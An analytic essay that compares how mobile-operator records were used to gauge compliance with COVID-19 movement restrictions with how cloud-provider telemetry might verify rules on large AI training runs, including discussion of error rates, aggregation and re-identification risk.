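# Verifying compliance from infrastructure records: mobile-operator data on movement restrictions and cloud telemetry on large AI training runs

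## What phone networks and cloud providers record, and the argument from one to the other

Companies that run shared infrastructure, such as phone networks and data centres, record who used it, when and how much. Those records sometimes show whether users followed a rule. This makes them valuable to a verifier, the party checking compliance, because it can ask a few companies instead of watching everyone.

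During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used phone records to judge whether populations were obeying movement restrictions. In April 2020, the European Commission asked mobile operators for anonymised counts of movements between areas. *On the Use of Data from Multiple Mobile Network Operators in Europe* (Vespe, Iacus and colleagues, 2021) reports that within a few months 17 operators were sending daily data covering 22 EU member states and Norway.

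Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed a comparable role for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers in their data centres. Developers of the most capable AI models often rent the chips they need, and the provider knows how many chips they use and for how long. They argue that the provider could therefore help check compliance with rules on very large AI projects without reading anybody's code or data. Their main precedents are banks and airlines, and they cite telecoms only for laws that require operators to retain records. But the phone case looks like a closer fit, because there too a company's routine technical logs were used to answer a question that nobody had in mind when the logging began.

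### What a mobile operator records

A mobile network is a set of radio antennas, each covering an area called a cell. *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (Jacques, 2018) reports that cells in and around towns are typically between a few hundred metres and a few kilometres across, and that cells in thinly populated areas are much larger. When a phone connects, the operator can log the device, the cell and the time, and all later inferences about movement start from these records.

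The most widely studied phone-network record is the call detail record, which the operator creates when somebody makes a call, sends a text or opens a data connection. In a sample that Jacques prints, a call from one SIM card starts at 15:22:12 on 18 January 2018 and lasts 456 seconds. It goes through base station 12 to a phone on base station 365. A record like this usually locates the caller only at the start of the call, because most operators store only the cell in which a call began.

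Signalling records are denser because signalling, the traffic by which phone and network keep track of each other, continues when nobody is using the phone. It includes registering on the network, moving from one cell to the next, and periodic updates, which may come after 15 to 30 minutes of inactivity according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of data sources for estimating poverty. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) worked with such records inside a large European operator for *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*. Each event in their data has an anonymised device identifier, the radio sector (a slice of the area around a mast), a timestamp, and a success or failure code.

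How much of a person's day this captures depends on the system. In the GSM design that Jacques describes, an idle phone can move between cells without contacting the network while it stays inside a larger zone called a location area. The Paris region had almost 10,000 base stations in 32 such areas. But the US Supreme Court said in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018, reproduced by FindLaw) that most smartphones contact the network several times a minute, even when the owner is not using them. Both accounts can be true because apps exchange data in the background, so a smartphone is seldom idle for long. Investigators in the Carpenter case obtained 12,898 location points for one man's phone over 127 days, about 101 a day, from records of the calls he made and received.

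Operators keep all this for their own reasons. They use call records for billing, which is why they archive them and do not alter old ones. They use location records to find weak spots in coverage and to settle roaming charges with each other. Some run systems that monitor signalling traffic so that engineers can trace faults, though Jacques notes that not every operator has one. The network continuously overwrites the register that lists each phone's current location area, so an analyst who wants a history has to copy it in real time.

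### What a cloud provider records

A customer who rents AI chips gets access to servers, or nodes, each of which may hold several chips. To bill the customer, the provider has to know what hardware they used and for how long. Providers meter on-demand rentals in units ranging from a second to an hour. They also meter data moving in and out of the data centre, and sometimes charge for it.

Besides billing records, cloud providers collect telemetry, which is data that equipment sends about its own operation. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies, interviewed six commercial providers, and concluded that providers already measure power consumption and network traffic between nodes to keep the service running properly. Some also collect more detailed measurements from inside each node, such as how busy a chip's cores are. Providers do not normally collect the customer's code,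 data or training settings.

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses detailed logs from a large academic cluster of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. The logs give each chip's power draw in watts, its activity and clock speed, its server's network traffic in megabytes per second, and the number and name of its job. Compressed, they take up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day, a negligible share of each server's more than five terabytes of local storage. Job names are probably the part of these logs that a cloud provider is least likely to have. A university runs the scheduler that assigns work on its own cluster, while a company renting a block of machines may well run its own scheduler and share nothing from it with the provider.

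Cloud providers record data for much the same reasons as phone companies. According to Google Cloud's *cloud privacy notice*, the company processes what it calls service data to bill customers, detect outages, recommend cheaper or faster configurations, stop fraud and meet legal obligations. Under the notice, Google keeps most types of this data for up to 180 days, but usually keeps payment and billing data for at least five years. A verifier investigating a training project a year after it ended might therefore find the invoices but little of the technical detail.

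### Metadata and content

Metadata are records of when and where an activity happened and how much of it there was. Content is what somebody said, stored or computed. The two are easy to tell apart for phones. *Investigating population dynamics of the Kumbh Mela* (2015), a study of crowds at an Indian religious festival, explains that a call detail record holds the two numbers, the start time, the duration and the nearest towers, but not the conversation.

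Cloud companies draw a similar line in their terms. The *Data Privacy FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, define customer content as the software and data that customers transfer to AWS and any results they compute from these. This definition includes trained AI models but excludes account and billing information, as well as the labels and identifiers that customers attach to the machines they manage. Google Cloud separates service data from customer data in roughly the same way.

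| | Mobile operator | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Device or SIM identifier | Customer account |
| Where | Cell or sector | Which machines, in which data centre |
| When | Time of each connection | Start and end of rental, plus regular readings |
| How much | Call duration, data volume | Chip-hours, power, network traffic |
| Content | Words of calls and texts | Code, data and model weights |

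The metadata that phone networks and cloud providers hold can be sensitive even without any content. Zanella and colleagues use no content to estimate where a phone's owner lives. They find the 500-metre grid square where the phone spent the most time between midnight and 8 a.m. over two weeks. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court refused to treat location data as ordinary business records for a similar reason: months of it expose a person's private life.

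Companies face a similar problem. Heim and colleagues correctly describe measurements of chip use as essentially metadata. But a rival who learns how many chips a developer is running, and since when, may be able to work out how large the developer's next model will be and roughly when to expect it. Customers want to hide such competitive secrets from rivals, but a promise to protect content doesn't cover them because they are not content.

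### Training runs, thresholds and errors

Rules on AI computation use a small vocabulary of their own. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data. A language model, for instance, goes through a huge body of text predicting the next word, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question about train times. (Statisticians use the same word for drawing conclusions from data; that sense always appears here as "statistical inference".)

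The size of a training run is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion FLOPs. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and required developers to report training runs above it.

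Heim and colleagues equate that number to around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their theoretical peak. This looks somewhat high. The H100's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic is just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and at 34% of that, about 38,000 chips would be enough. Either way, few customers rent on this scale, and a provider can identify them from its billing records.

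Any test that a verifier applies to such records will make mistakes. Its detection rate is the share of violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Suppose a cloud hosts 10 training runs that break a rule and 1,000 jobs that do not, and a test flags 9 of the violations and 50 of the innocent jobs. The test has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, but 50 of its 59 alarms are wrong. Heim and colleagues point out that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

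### The argument in five premises

The argument from phone networks to cloud providers is that mobile operators' records let governments check movement restrictions without tracking individuals, and cloud providers hold comparable records, so a verifier could check rules on large training runs in a comparable way. This argument holds only if five things are true.

1. A third party's records already hold a trace of the behaviour. A phone that travels across town connects to new cells on the way, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. If the trace exists already, the verifier does not have to persuade anyone to install new equipment.

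2. The trace shows whether people are keeping the rule. This asks for more than a trace. A phone's presence three kilometres from home fits a forbidden party and a permitted trip to the pharmacy equally well, and a bill for chip-hours does not distinguish training from inference.

3. The verifier can get its answer without exposing those recorded. Operators rely on aggregation, which replaces individual records with counts or averages over a group, and on a suppression threshold, the smallest group for which they release a figure.

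4. The record-keeper is independent of the parties it records and sees nearly all of the behaviour. A phone company has little stake in whether a given subscriber stays at home. Some leading AI developers, on the other hand, run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

5. Law and contract permit the use. The investigators in *Carpenter* had a court order, and the Supreme Court held that they generally needed a warrant.

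Many proposals for regulating AI computation rely on the second premise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that they assume, without saying so, that somebody can reliably identify training. Cloud providers may not know enough to do this today. *Workload Intelligence* (2024), a proposal for letting cloud platforms and their customers' software exchange more information, calls customers' work "essentially opaque" to the platform, which typically learns little more than the type of virtual machine (a software-defined share of a server).

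Microsoft had the same difficulty with its own teams. *Towards Cloud Efficiency with Large-scale Workload Characterization* (2024) reports a survey of the owners of 188 internal workloads, spread over more than 100,000 virtual machines. The researchers had to ask because facts such as whether a job could tolerate delay were often not readily available. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because tolerance for delay depends on the owner's needs. Telemetry has a better chance of detecting whether a machine is training a model, since that is something the machine is doing.

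On the third premise, projects using phone data have already had to deal with commercial secrecy as well as privacy. To turn operators' records into official statistics, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has designed a system that keeps individual records on the operator's premises and releases only aggregates. In the demonstration, a filter also removed every count below a minimum size. Combining several operators' figures gives each operator some extra protection for business-sensitive information. The business secrets in this system belong to the phone companies rather than the people counted, but in a cloud the party being observed has business secrets too.

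The premises may hold for phone networks but fail for clouds. A verifier using phone data wants to know what a population is doing, and each person is a tiny part of a count drawn from millions of subscribers, most of whom have no other ties to the operator. With cloud telemetry, the verifier wants to know what a particular company is doing, and the few companies large enough to matter have secrets to keep from each other and sometimes own the data centre themselves.

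## How operator records show whether a population is obeying movement restrictions

An analyst takes several steps to turn an operator's connection records into a statement such as "movement in this district has fallen by 60%", and most of those steps involve a choice that can change the figure.

### From connection events to a percentage

Operator records are lists of connection events. *Country-wide mobility changes observed using mobile phone data during COVID-19 pandemic* (Heiler, Reisch and colleagues, 2020) uses records from one large Austrian operator, covering about a billion events a day from 4.5 million devices. In 80% of cases, a device's next event came within 1.7 minutes. The researchers excluded machines with SIM cards, foreign visitors and customers of companies that resell the operator's network, which left about 1.2 million handsets.

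Other projects had sparser records. Szocska, Pollner and colleagues (2021) used Hungarian call detail records in *Countrywide population movement monitoring using mobile devices generated (big) data*. If someone starts a call at home and is still talking when they reach the next town, these records show that person only at home during the call.

The analyst then has to distinguish stops from passing through, since a train passenger may connect to dozens of cells without visiting any of the places they cover. The usual method is to count a stop only if the phone stays in an area for a minimum time. Heiler and colleagues set this at 10 minutes, while Calabrese, Cobelli and colleagues at Vodafone Italy chose 30 in *Using Vodafone mobile phone network data to provide insights into citizens mobility* (2021). A longer minimum filters out more noise, such as a phone switching between two masts while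 its owner sits still, but it also misses short visits, such as a quick trip to the bakery.

To tell whether people are staying at home, an analyst needs to know where they live. Lutu, Perino and colleagues (2020), in *A Characterization of the COVID-19 Pandemic Impact on a Mobile Network Operator*, studied customers of O2 in the UK. They took each phone's home location to be the mast it connected to for longest between midnight and 8 a.m., and required at least 14 such nights in February 2020. About 16 million of roughly 22 million users met that requirement. The researchers then compared the number of inferred residents in each local authority district with official population estimates. The two matched closely, with an r² of 0.955 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit).

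Privacy measures can make this step much less precise. The Austrian operator encrypted each phone's identifier with a key that it changed every 24 hours, so nobody could follow a phone from one day to the next. Heiler and colleagues had to infer a new "night location" every day from where the phone was between 8 p.m. and midnight. A person who left Vienna to stay in Tyrol would be counted as a Tyrol resident from the first evening. Lutu and colleagues had identifiers that lasted for weeks, so they could see that about 10% of London's residents had temporarily moved elsewhere.

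The next step is to measure movement each day. The simplest measure is the number of trips, meaning changes from one stop to another. Another is the share of phones that stayed in or near their home cell all day. Brazilian operators built their index this way, by comparing where phones spent the day with where they had been the night before (de Alarcon, Salevsky and colleagues, 2021, *The contribution of telco data to fight the COVID-19 pandemic*).

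Researchers who care about distance often use the radius of gyration, which measures how widely a phone's day spreads around its average position:

r = √( Σ wᵢdᵢ² / Σ wᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the time spent at place i, and dᵢ is the distance from that place to the time-weighted centre of the day. If somebody spends 16 hours at home and 8 hours at an office 9 km away, the centre lies 3 km from home and 6 km from the office, so r is the square root of (16 × 9 + 8 × 36) / 24, or about 4.2 km. If the same person stays home except for one hour at a supermarket 2 km away, r drops to about 400 metres. The name is not quite standard, since Calabrese and colleagues use it for a circle around the home that contains most of a phone's movements.

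Lutu and colleagues also computed entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the day that a phone spends at mast i. Entropy is zero for a phone that stays at one mast, and is high for a phone that divides its time evenly among many. During the UK lockdown, entropy fell less than the radius of gyration did. People still went to different places, but closer to home.

After these calculations for single phones, the operator adds up the results by area, often in an origin-destination matrix, a table of how many trips went from each area to each other area. It then deletes the small counts, because a trip that only three people made might reveal who they were. Vodafone Italy removed any flow of fewer than 15 trips between two towns. ONS Data Science Campus' *Case study* explains that the UK statistics office received BT data with counts under 20 removed and the rest rounded to the nearest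 10. o2 Germany (2022) gives the example of a count of young women on a Munich square, which it would release for a group of five.

Some operators then scale their counts up to the whole population. Swisscom's *Understand how Switzerland moves* counts each trip by a customer from Lausanne as two, because the company has half the market there. BT's figures were weighted more finely, by home area, sex and age band.

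The last step is to compare the result with a baseline that represents normal life. Szocska and colleagues calculated the percentage change in each day's count from the average for the same weekday in February 2020, treating public holidays as Sundays. Lutu and colleagues compared every day with the average of a single week, 23 February to 1 March.

Suppose an operator has 40,000 devices with known home cells in a district. On a normal Tuesday 30,000 of them leave their home cell, and on a Tuesday under lockdown 12,000 do, a fall of 60%. If the operator has a quarter of the market, scaling the counts to the whole population gives 120,000 and 48,000, which is still a fall of 60%. Market share doesn't affect the percentage change for a single district as long as the share stays constant. It does matter when an analyst adds up counts from districts where the operator's share differs.

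The same counts can produce quite different headline figures. The share of devices leaving home fell from 75% to 30%, a drop of 45 percentage points, while the number staying home rose from 10,000 to 28,000, an increase of 180%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily misjudge how much behaviour changed.

Suppression can distort the figure too. Suppose 30 people normally travel from this district to a certain village and 12 do so under lockdown, again a fall of 60%. If the operator deletes counts below 15, an analyst who treats the missing count as zero will report a fall of 100%. Lockdowns push many flows below the minimum at once, so this error consistently exaggerates the fall. Larger areas reduce the problem but lose local detail.

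### What the national studies found

Movement fell sharply almost everywhere researchers looked. The table gives some of the main results. The figure for Lombardy, the region around Milan, comes from Privacy International's *Italy*, which summarises press reports. The Estonian figure comes from Migration Data Portal's *COVID-19 Mobility Analysis of Statistics Estonia*.

| Place | Measure | Change | Source |
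|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Commuters at metro stations | Down over 80% | Heiler and colleagues |
| Austria | Median radius of gyration | 2 km to 800 m | Heiler and colleagues |
| UK (O2) | Average radius of gyration | Down 50% | Lutu and colleagues |
| UK (BT) | Share of people using only one or two masts all day | Up about 20 points | ONS Data Science Campus |
| Lombardy | Overall movement | Down just under 60% | Privacy International |
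| Estonia | Average distance travelled per day | 27.5 km to 17.6 km | Migration Data Portal |

These rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the places by obedience. The two British rows describe the same lockdown but differ because one measures distance and the other counts people. Vienna's 80% is for commuting by metro, which stops completely when an office closes, while a median for all of Austria includes people who hardly travelled before the restrictions.

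The Vienna figure also has the cleanest method. Underground stations have their own small cells, so a phone that connects to one is almost certainly in the metro, and the researchers only had to count distinct phones per day. By late May, after the official end of the lockdown, the metro count had recovered to only 52.5% of its early March level. Across the country, the number of devices with a radius below 500 metres almost doubled.

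Hungary's study had by far the best coverage, because its three operators served 98.7% of the country's 8.6 million mobile subscribers. For each of 3,155 settlements (with each district of Budapest treated as one), each operator counted the phones it had recorded in at least two settlements that day and the phones it had recorded in only one. The operators handed over only those totals, and a government team merged them into a mobility index and a stay-at-home index. As a check, the researchers compared the stay-at-home index with Google's figures for time spent at home, which come from smartphones with location history switched on. The two followed very similar curves but diverged at weekends and on public holidays, probably because the baselines differed.

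The indices were detailed enough to show the timing of particular events. Mobility dropped when schools closed in mid-March, then jumped for one day when the government announced its stay-at-home rule and people rushed to supermarkets and pharmacies. At the end of March, Hungarian media reported, based on anecdotes, that city people were moving to their weekend houses around Lake Balaton. The indices confirmed these reports. On 5 April, mobility was at least 50% above its baseline in most settlements near the lake, and 800% above it in some. The government then authorised mayors to impose local restrictions.

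The 800% figure was measured against February, when a summer resort is nearly empty. A few hundred extra visitors can therefore multiply the count in a small village, and some of them would have come in any April. They had not necessarily broken a rule, because Hungary's curfew still permitted outdoor recreation. The data showed a movement of people that the existing rules had not prevented.

Officials in Lombardy used the figures to judge compliance day by day. On 6 April the region's vice-president, Fabrizio Sala, said that changes of cell on Sunday were 1% higher than a week earlier and that there were still too many movements (VareseNews, *Sala*, 2020). Two days later he called a mobility level of 40% very high and wanted to find the "most undisciplined areas" (Somazzi, *Mobilità al 40%, la preoccupazione della Regione*, 2020). At Easter the level was 25%, and Sala was satisfied (VareseNews,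 *I lombardi a Pasqua sono rimasti a casa*, 2020). That 15-point difference is mostly due to comparing a working day with Easter Sunday, and the 1% rise is small enough that better weather or slightly more phone use could explain it.

Vodafone's dashboard for Italian authorities made such comparisons routine. It showed the percentage of people away from home, how long they were out and how far they went, by municipality, with a delay of about half a day. Users could split the figures by age and sex, for instance, to see whether young people were ignoring the restrictions. Calabrese and colleagues checked their estimates against pedestrian counts and venue ticket sales. These checks test whether the system counts people correctly, which is easier than testing whether it measures obedience.

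Estonia's project explicitly aimed to track compliance. It found that people spent an average of 20 hours a day in their main location, and that restrictions added after the first weeks had no clear effect on movement. The second finding is probably more useful to a government because it suggests that people either were already doing what the extra rules required or ignored them. The phone data cannot show which explanation is right.

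Harrison, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Monitoring the impact of the 2020-2021 COVID-19 mobility restrictions*, report on work by the Flowminder Foundation, a non-profit that analyses operator data, in Curaçao, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Haiti, Namibia, Papua New Guinea and Sierra Leone. Movement dropped immediately after restrictions in all seven. In Haiti, the number of places that an average subscriber visited fell to about the level of a normal Sunday. After the rules were announced but before they took effect, people in Haiti and Ghana left the cities for the countryside and movement surged in Namibia, so announcing a restriction in advance can cause some of the travel it is meant to stop.

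The European Commission's project tried to make such figures comparable across countries, but the operators' methods differed in the ways already described. Vespe and colleagues explain that most operators required a stop of 15 to 60 minutes to record a movement, while a few required a phone to spend most of a longer window, such as eight hours, in a new area. The same journey could therefore be counted in one country but not in another. Some operators also scaled their counts to the population, while others did not. The Commission's researchers merged the data into larger areas and compared trends instead of absolute numbers, but lost much of the local detail as a result.

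The European Commission study *Mobility and Economic Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions in Italy* (Vespe, Minora and colleagues, 2021) covers the winter of 2020–21, when Italy assigned each region a colour according to its epidemic risk. Total movements fell by 36.9% when a region went from yellow, the mildest tier, to red, the strictest, and by 28% when it went from orange to red. Because regions changed colour at different times, this is stronger evidence that the rules affected movement than a single national before-and-after comparison. But regions turned red when their epidemics worsened, so fear of infection may account for part of the fall.

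### What a fall in movement proves

Operator records show whether a phone left its home cell, which is seldom exactly what the rules prohibit. Italy's red zones allowed trips for work, school and health. Swissinfo's *Did the Swiss stay at home during the coronavirus lockdown?* notes that people in Switzerland could go out for fresh air and exercise. In the district with 40,000 devices, 12,000 left their home cell under lockdown. Anywhere from none to all of their owners could have broken the rules, depending on how many had a permitted reason to leave. Total violations could even exceed 12,000, because the records miss people who break the rules within their home cell, for example by inviting neighbours to a forbidden dinner.

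To narrow that range, a verifier needs information from outside the network. If the verifier estimates from employment statistics that 9,000 of the 12,000 had jobs exempt from the lockdown, the remaining 3,000 are some mixture of shoppers, dog walkers and violators. Privacy International reports that Lombardy's analysis took account of permitted trips for work and health. Network records don't show why people travel, so at best the analysis allowed for the expected number of such trips.

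Movement counts are better evidence of compliance when the rule has few exceptions. A night curfew, for example, allows much less legitimate movement than a daytime lockdown. After Lombardy introduced a curfew from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. in October 2020, movements in Milan province between 11 p.m. and midnight fell by about a third on weekdays and by over two thirds on Fridays and Saturdays. The Friday and Saturday drop looks like nightlife stopping. Much of the remaining weekday movement may have been people coming off late shifts, but the counts don't show how much.

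Changes over time are ambiguous for a similar reason. Within each Italian tier, movement gradually rose again after the first weeks. Compliance may have declined, and the Commission's researchers consider the possibility that people relax when they notice weak enforcement. But they also suggest that people at first stay home more than the law requires, then learn what the exemptions allow, in which case movement rises while compliance stays the same.

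Movement can also fall for reasons other than an order. In the UK, the average radius of gyration was already down 20% in the week before the lockdown of 23 March, after the government had recommended working from home. People in western Austria, where the country's first cases appeared, also moved less before the official announcement. Lutu and colleagues conclude that only the enforced order significantly reduced mobility, which seems too strong given the 20% fall they found before the UK lockdown. Anyone judging whether a rule works needs to know why movement fell, though the cause hardly matters for forecasting infections.

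Phone movements also don't always match people's movements. Heiler and colleagues point out that somebody who goes out without a phone produces no movement in the data. Children and some old people have no phone, while other people carry two. In Namibia, mobility indicators fell after a change in tariffs, mainly because people were using their phones less. This problem is worst for call detail records, which are created only when a phone is used.

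Subscribers may also differ from the rest of the population. The close match between O2's inferred residents and the official estimates shows that its customers are spread across the country much like the population, but they may still travel differently. Customers of a discount brand, for instance, might include more shop workers who had to keep commuting. Vodafone Italy also removed customers who had not given permission for the use of their location, and Swisscom excludes those who opt out. Hungary's near-complete coverage avoids most of these problems, which is a good reason to include every operator where possible.

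Operator records miss movement within a single cell. Heiler and colleagues put their location accuracy at about 500 metres in cities and a couple of kilometres in the countryside, so their finding that devices with a radius below 500 metres almost doubled is at the limit of what the network can resolve. In a village with one mast, a resident can visit every house without the records showing any movement. For this reason, Calabrese and colleagues describe their share of people away from home as a lower bound.

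Many of these errors distort the measured fall in movement less than they distort the counts, because they affect both the normal day and the lockdown day. If coarse cells hide one in five of the people who go out, the true numbers in the example district are 37,500 on the normal day and 15,000 under lockdown, and the fall is still 60%. The errors stop cancelling out when the share of people missed changes. Under lockdown, people replace long commutes with short walks, which are easier to miss. If the records still miss one in five on the normal day but half under lockdown, the true lockdown number is 24,000 and the real fall is only 36%.

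So a fall of 60% is good evidence that behaviour changed a lot, but fairly weak evidence of what share of people complied. Governments mostly wanted the first kind of evidence, to learn whether a lockdown was changing behaviour at all, where it was having the least effect, and when the effect was wearing off. It is less clear how much this evidence changed their decisions. De Alarcon and colleagues, all employees of the phone company Telefónica, describe projects in six countries, including an Argentine index built to supervise compliance with isolation. They say they would have liked more feedback from governments on how they used the figures.

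### Average compliance and individual violations

A measure that tracks a population well can be nearly useless for judging one person. The 12,000 devices that left their home cells were enough to show that movement in the district had fallen, but leaving the home cell is a poor test of whether someone broke the rules. Suppose that 1,000 of the district's 40,000 device owners break the rules on a given day, and that 900 of them leave their home cell to do it. If the verifier treats leaving the home cell as a sign of violation, the test has a detection rate of 90%. But it also flags the other 11,100 people who went out, a false-alarm rate of about 28%, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are wrong.

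Average movement can be compared across days without knowing why each person travelled. A nurse travelling to a night shift adds one trip to the count on both the normal day and the lockdown day, which leaves the difference unchanged. Accusing the nurse of breaking the rules would require knowing the purpose of that trip, and the operator does not have that information. Police therefore still had to deal with people individually. ADR Scotland's *Was there an association between police enforcement and health vulnerabilities* describes the powers UK police received to issue fixed penalty notices.

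People also have less reason to evade tracking when their movements are reported only as part of an average. Anyone can evade it completely by leaving their phone at home, but a person counted among 40,000 gains nothing by doing so, because being counted carries no penalty. Once a record can lead to a fine, the people who break the restrictions most have the strongest reason to leave their phones behind.

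Some countries did monitor individuals. Szocska and colleagues mention South Korea's official apps, which traced contacts and monitored people in home quarantine. Breaches of quarantine are much easier to infer than breaches of a lockdown, because the authorities already know who the person is and where they must stay. Few outings are legitimate, so a phone that leaves the address is a strong sign of a breach. Monitoring quarantine also requires more precise locations than cell tower data can provide, and Szocska and colleagues recommend smartphone location for that purpose and operator records for whole populations. However, people have to install an app and keep it running, and Szocska and colleagues regard compulsory use by a whole population as a serious infringement of civil liberties.

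Errors, even rare ones, also have more serious consequences when each record concerns a particular suspect. British police have long requested metadata of this kind, known as communications data, to investigate named suspects. *The other side of communications data* (Smith, 2014, updated November 2026) puts the current error rate at about 0.46% of requests, which would be excellent for a mobility index. Yet between 2008 and 2025 the errors included 89 serious cases, such as police searching an innocent person's home or arresting the wrong person, and 2025 was worse than any of the previous four years. These errors occurred in criminal investigations rather than lockdown checks.

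Mobile-operator data can be more specific than a national average without identifying individuals. Calabrese and colleagues say that authorities could use Vodafone's dashboard to "send controls in specific and well identified areas". The data identifies a municipality, and police officers then find the people breaking the restrictions. Nobody receives a fine based on phone data alone, but residents of that municipality are more likely to meet a patrol because of their neighbours' movements.

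### Looking for gatherings in Switzerland

On 21 March 2020 the Swiss government banned gatherings of more than five people in public places. The Federal Office of Public Health had been looking into whether phone data could verify compliance with its distancing rules, according to a briefing by the law firm Walder Wyss, *Analysis of mobile phone data during the COVID-19 pandemic in Switzerland* (2020). Swisscom, the country's largest operator, then gave the office access to its analysis platform. Swisscom (2020) said the purpose was to tell the authorities whether people were complying with the ban.

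The office received ordinary mobility data as well as a more unusual map of crowds. Distance travelled fell by around 50% compared with a typical earlier month, and fell most in Ticino, the canton next to Lombardy. The map marked every 100-by-100-metre square that contained at least 20 SIM cards, using approximate locations from the previous day. Swissinfo's *Mobile phone data show Swiss are keeping their distance* reports that the analysis covered only public spaces and left out residential areas and business premises.

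Swisscom's map was a poor test of the ban on gatherings of six or more people, because it showed only groups with at least 20 of the company's own SIM cards. A group of six to nineteen people broke the ban without appearing on the map. Where Swisscom has half the market, as in Lausanne, a crowd would need about 40 people to reach the threshold.

The method can just as easily flag people who are obeying the rules. Four separate groups of five in the same square are all legal, but together they reach the threshold. Twenty people spread evenly over 10,000 square metres would each have 500 square metres to themselves. Location error can cause more false alarms. A presentation published by discover.swiss (2023) gives the platform's average accuracy as 150 metres, which is more than the width of a square, so a phone in an apartment block could easily be placed in the park across the street, despite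 the exclusion of residential areas. A marked square was therefore little more than a reason to look at the place.

*Switzerland virus cases top 10,000* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that news of the arrangement "sparked an outcry". Daniel Koch, who headed the health office's communicable diseases division, replied that this was retrospective analysis, not surveillance. The Swiss data protection commissioner examined the arrangement and concluded that the office saw only anonymous data and that the processing was lawful (EDÖB, *Zugang des BAG zu visualisierten Daten der Swisscom datenschutzrechtlich erlaubt*, 2020). But the commissioner also found that the public had been told too little, and Swisscom published more information.

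Koch's description seems fair about individuals, since nobody could read a name or a route off the map. But the map could show that more than 20 phones had been in one corner of a park the previous afternoon, and that small group may have been breaking the law. If the police had received this information within minutes, they could have gone there and fined everybody present. The delay prevented that. It was at least eight hours according to the commissioner's notice and 24 hours according to Swissinfo, and either is long enough for a crowd to go home.

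The threshold of 20 protected people in small groups, but it also set the smallest gathering that the health office could detect. A threshold of six would have matched the rule much better but would have exposed groups the size of a family. This conflict between privacy and detection hardly arises in a district of 40,000 devices, because removing counts below 20 leaves the total almost unchanged. It arises when the violation is about as small as the groups that the operator has promised to hide.

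Swisscom promised to stop supplying data to the health office once the emergency ordinance lapsed. The platform was a commercial product before the pandemic and remains one. Swisscom advertises *Mobility Insights* to customers in tourism, retail, advertising and planning as a source of movement data from 6 million SIM cards.

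## How well aggregation protects the people counted

Operators and governments usually described the pandemic's mobility data as anonymous. That word can mean individual records with the names removed, a table of counts, or a table of counts with random noise added, and these protect people to very different degrees. All three limit what a recipient, such as a health ministry or a newspaper reader, can learn, but none protects anyone from the operator, which still holds the original records.

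### Records without names

An operator that removes names from its records usually replaces each name with a code, so that analysts can still follow each phone from one antenna to the next. The resulting trace can still identify the phone's owner. Suppose you know that a colleague was at the office on Monday morning, at a certain gym on Tuesday evening and at two other places later in the month. If only one trace passes through all four places at the right times, it belongs to your colleague, and the rest of it shows where else they went.

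*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analysed 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four known combinations of antenna and hour were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the records coarser helped little. The share of unique traces fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

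The share of people who can be uniquely identified from a few location points depends on how much they use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points identify nearly 75% of subscribers in Shenzhen, where many seldom make calls.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that most people can still be singled out as datasets grow. Three known points from a trace singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in a sample of a million. Their statistical model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. These results count against an objection from some researchers and companies that traces look unique only because the datasets are small, and that a person would have many lookalikes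 in a whole country. El Emam, for example, had estimated that four points would single out just 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million.

That last figure is an extrapolation, and the proven lower bound is only 22%, though it rises to 87% with a fifth point. El Emam's figure has a worse problem, because his method assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one double, which gives the lowest risk mathematically possible. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied the method to their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true share was about 70%.

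A unique trace doesn't include a name, so an attacker needs to know the four points from another source to identify the person. A spouse or an employer already knows them, while a stranger might collect them from social media posts. Operators can also make the traces shorter. Because the Austrian operator changed its encryption key every 24 hours, an attacker would have needed several points from the same day, and a match would have exposed only that day's movements.

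### Rebuilding traces from counts

A computer can sometimes reconstruct individual people's movements from a table of counts, even if the table contains only entries such as "214 phones were connected to this mast at 9:30". *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed this. Until then, most data owners had assumed that releasing only counts was enough to protect the people counted. People mostly stay put at night, move continuously by day and make similar movements from one day to the next, so a computer can make a good guess at which of the people counted at one mast are the ones counted at another half an hour later.

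Xu and colleagues had a week of records for 100,000 customers of a Chinese mobile operator and two weeks for 15,500 users of an app, all in a city with more than 8,000 base stations. They reduced the records to the number of people at each station in each half hour, rebuilt individual traces from the counts alone, and compared the rebuilt traces with the originals. They placed people correctly 73% of the time in the operator's data and 91% of the time in the app's.

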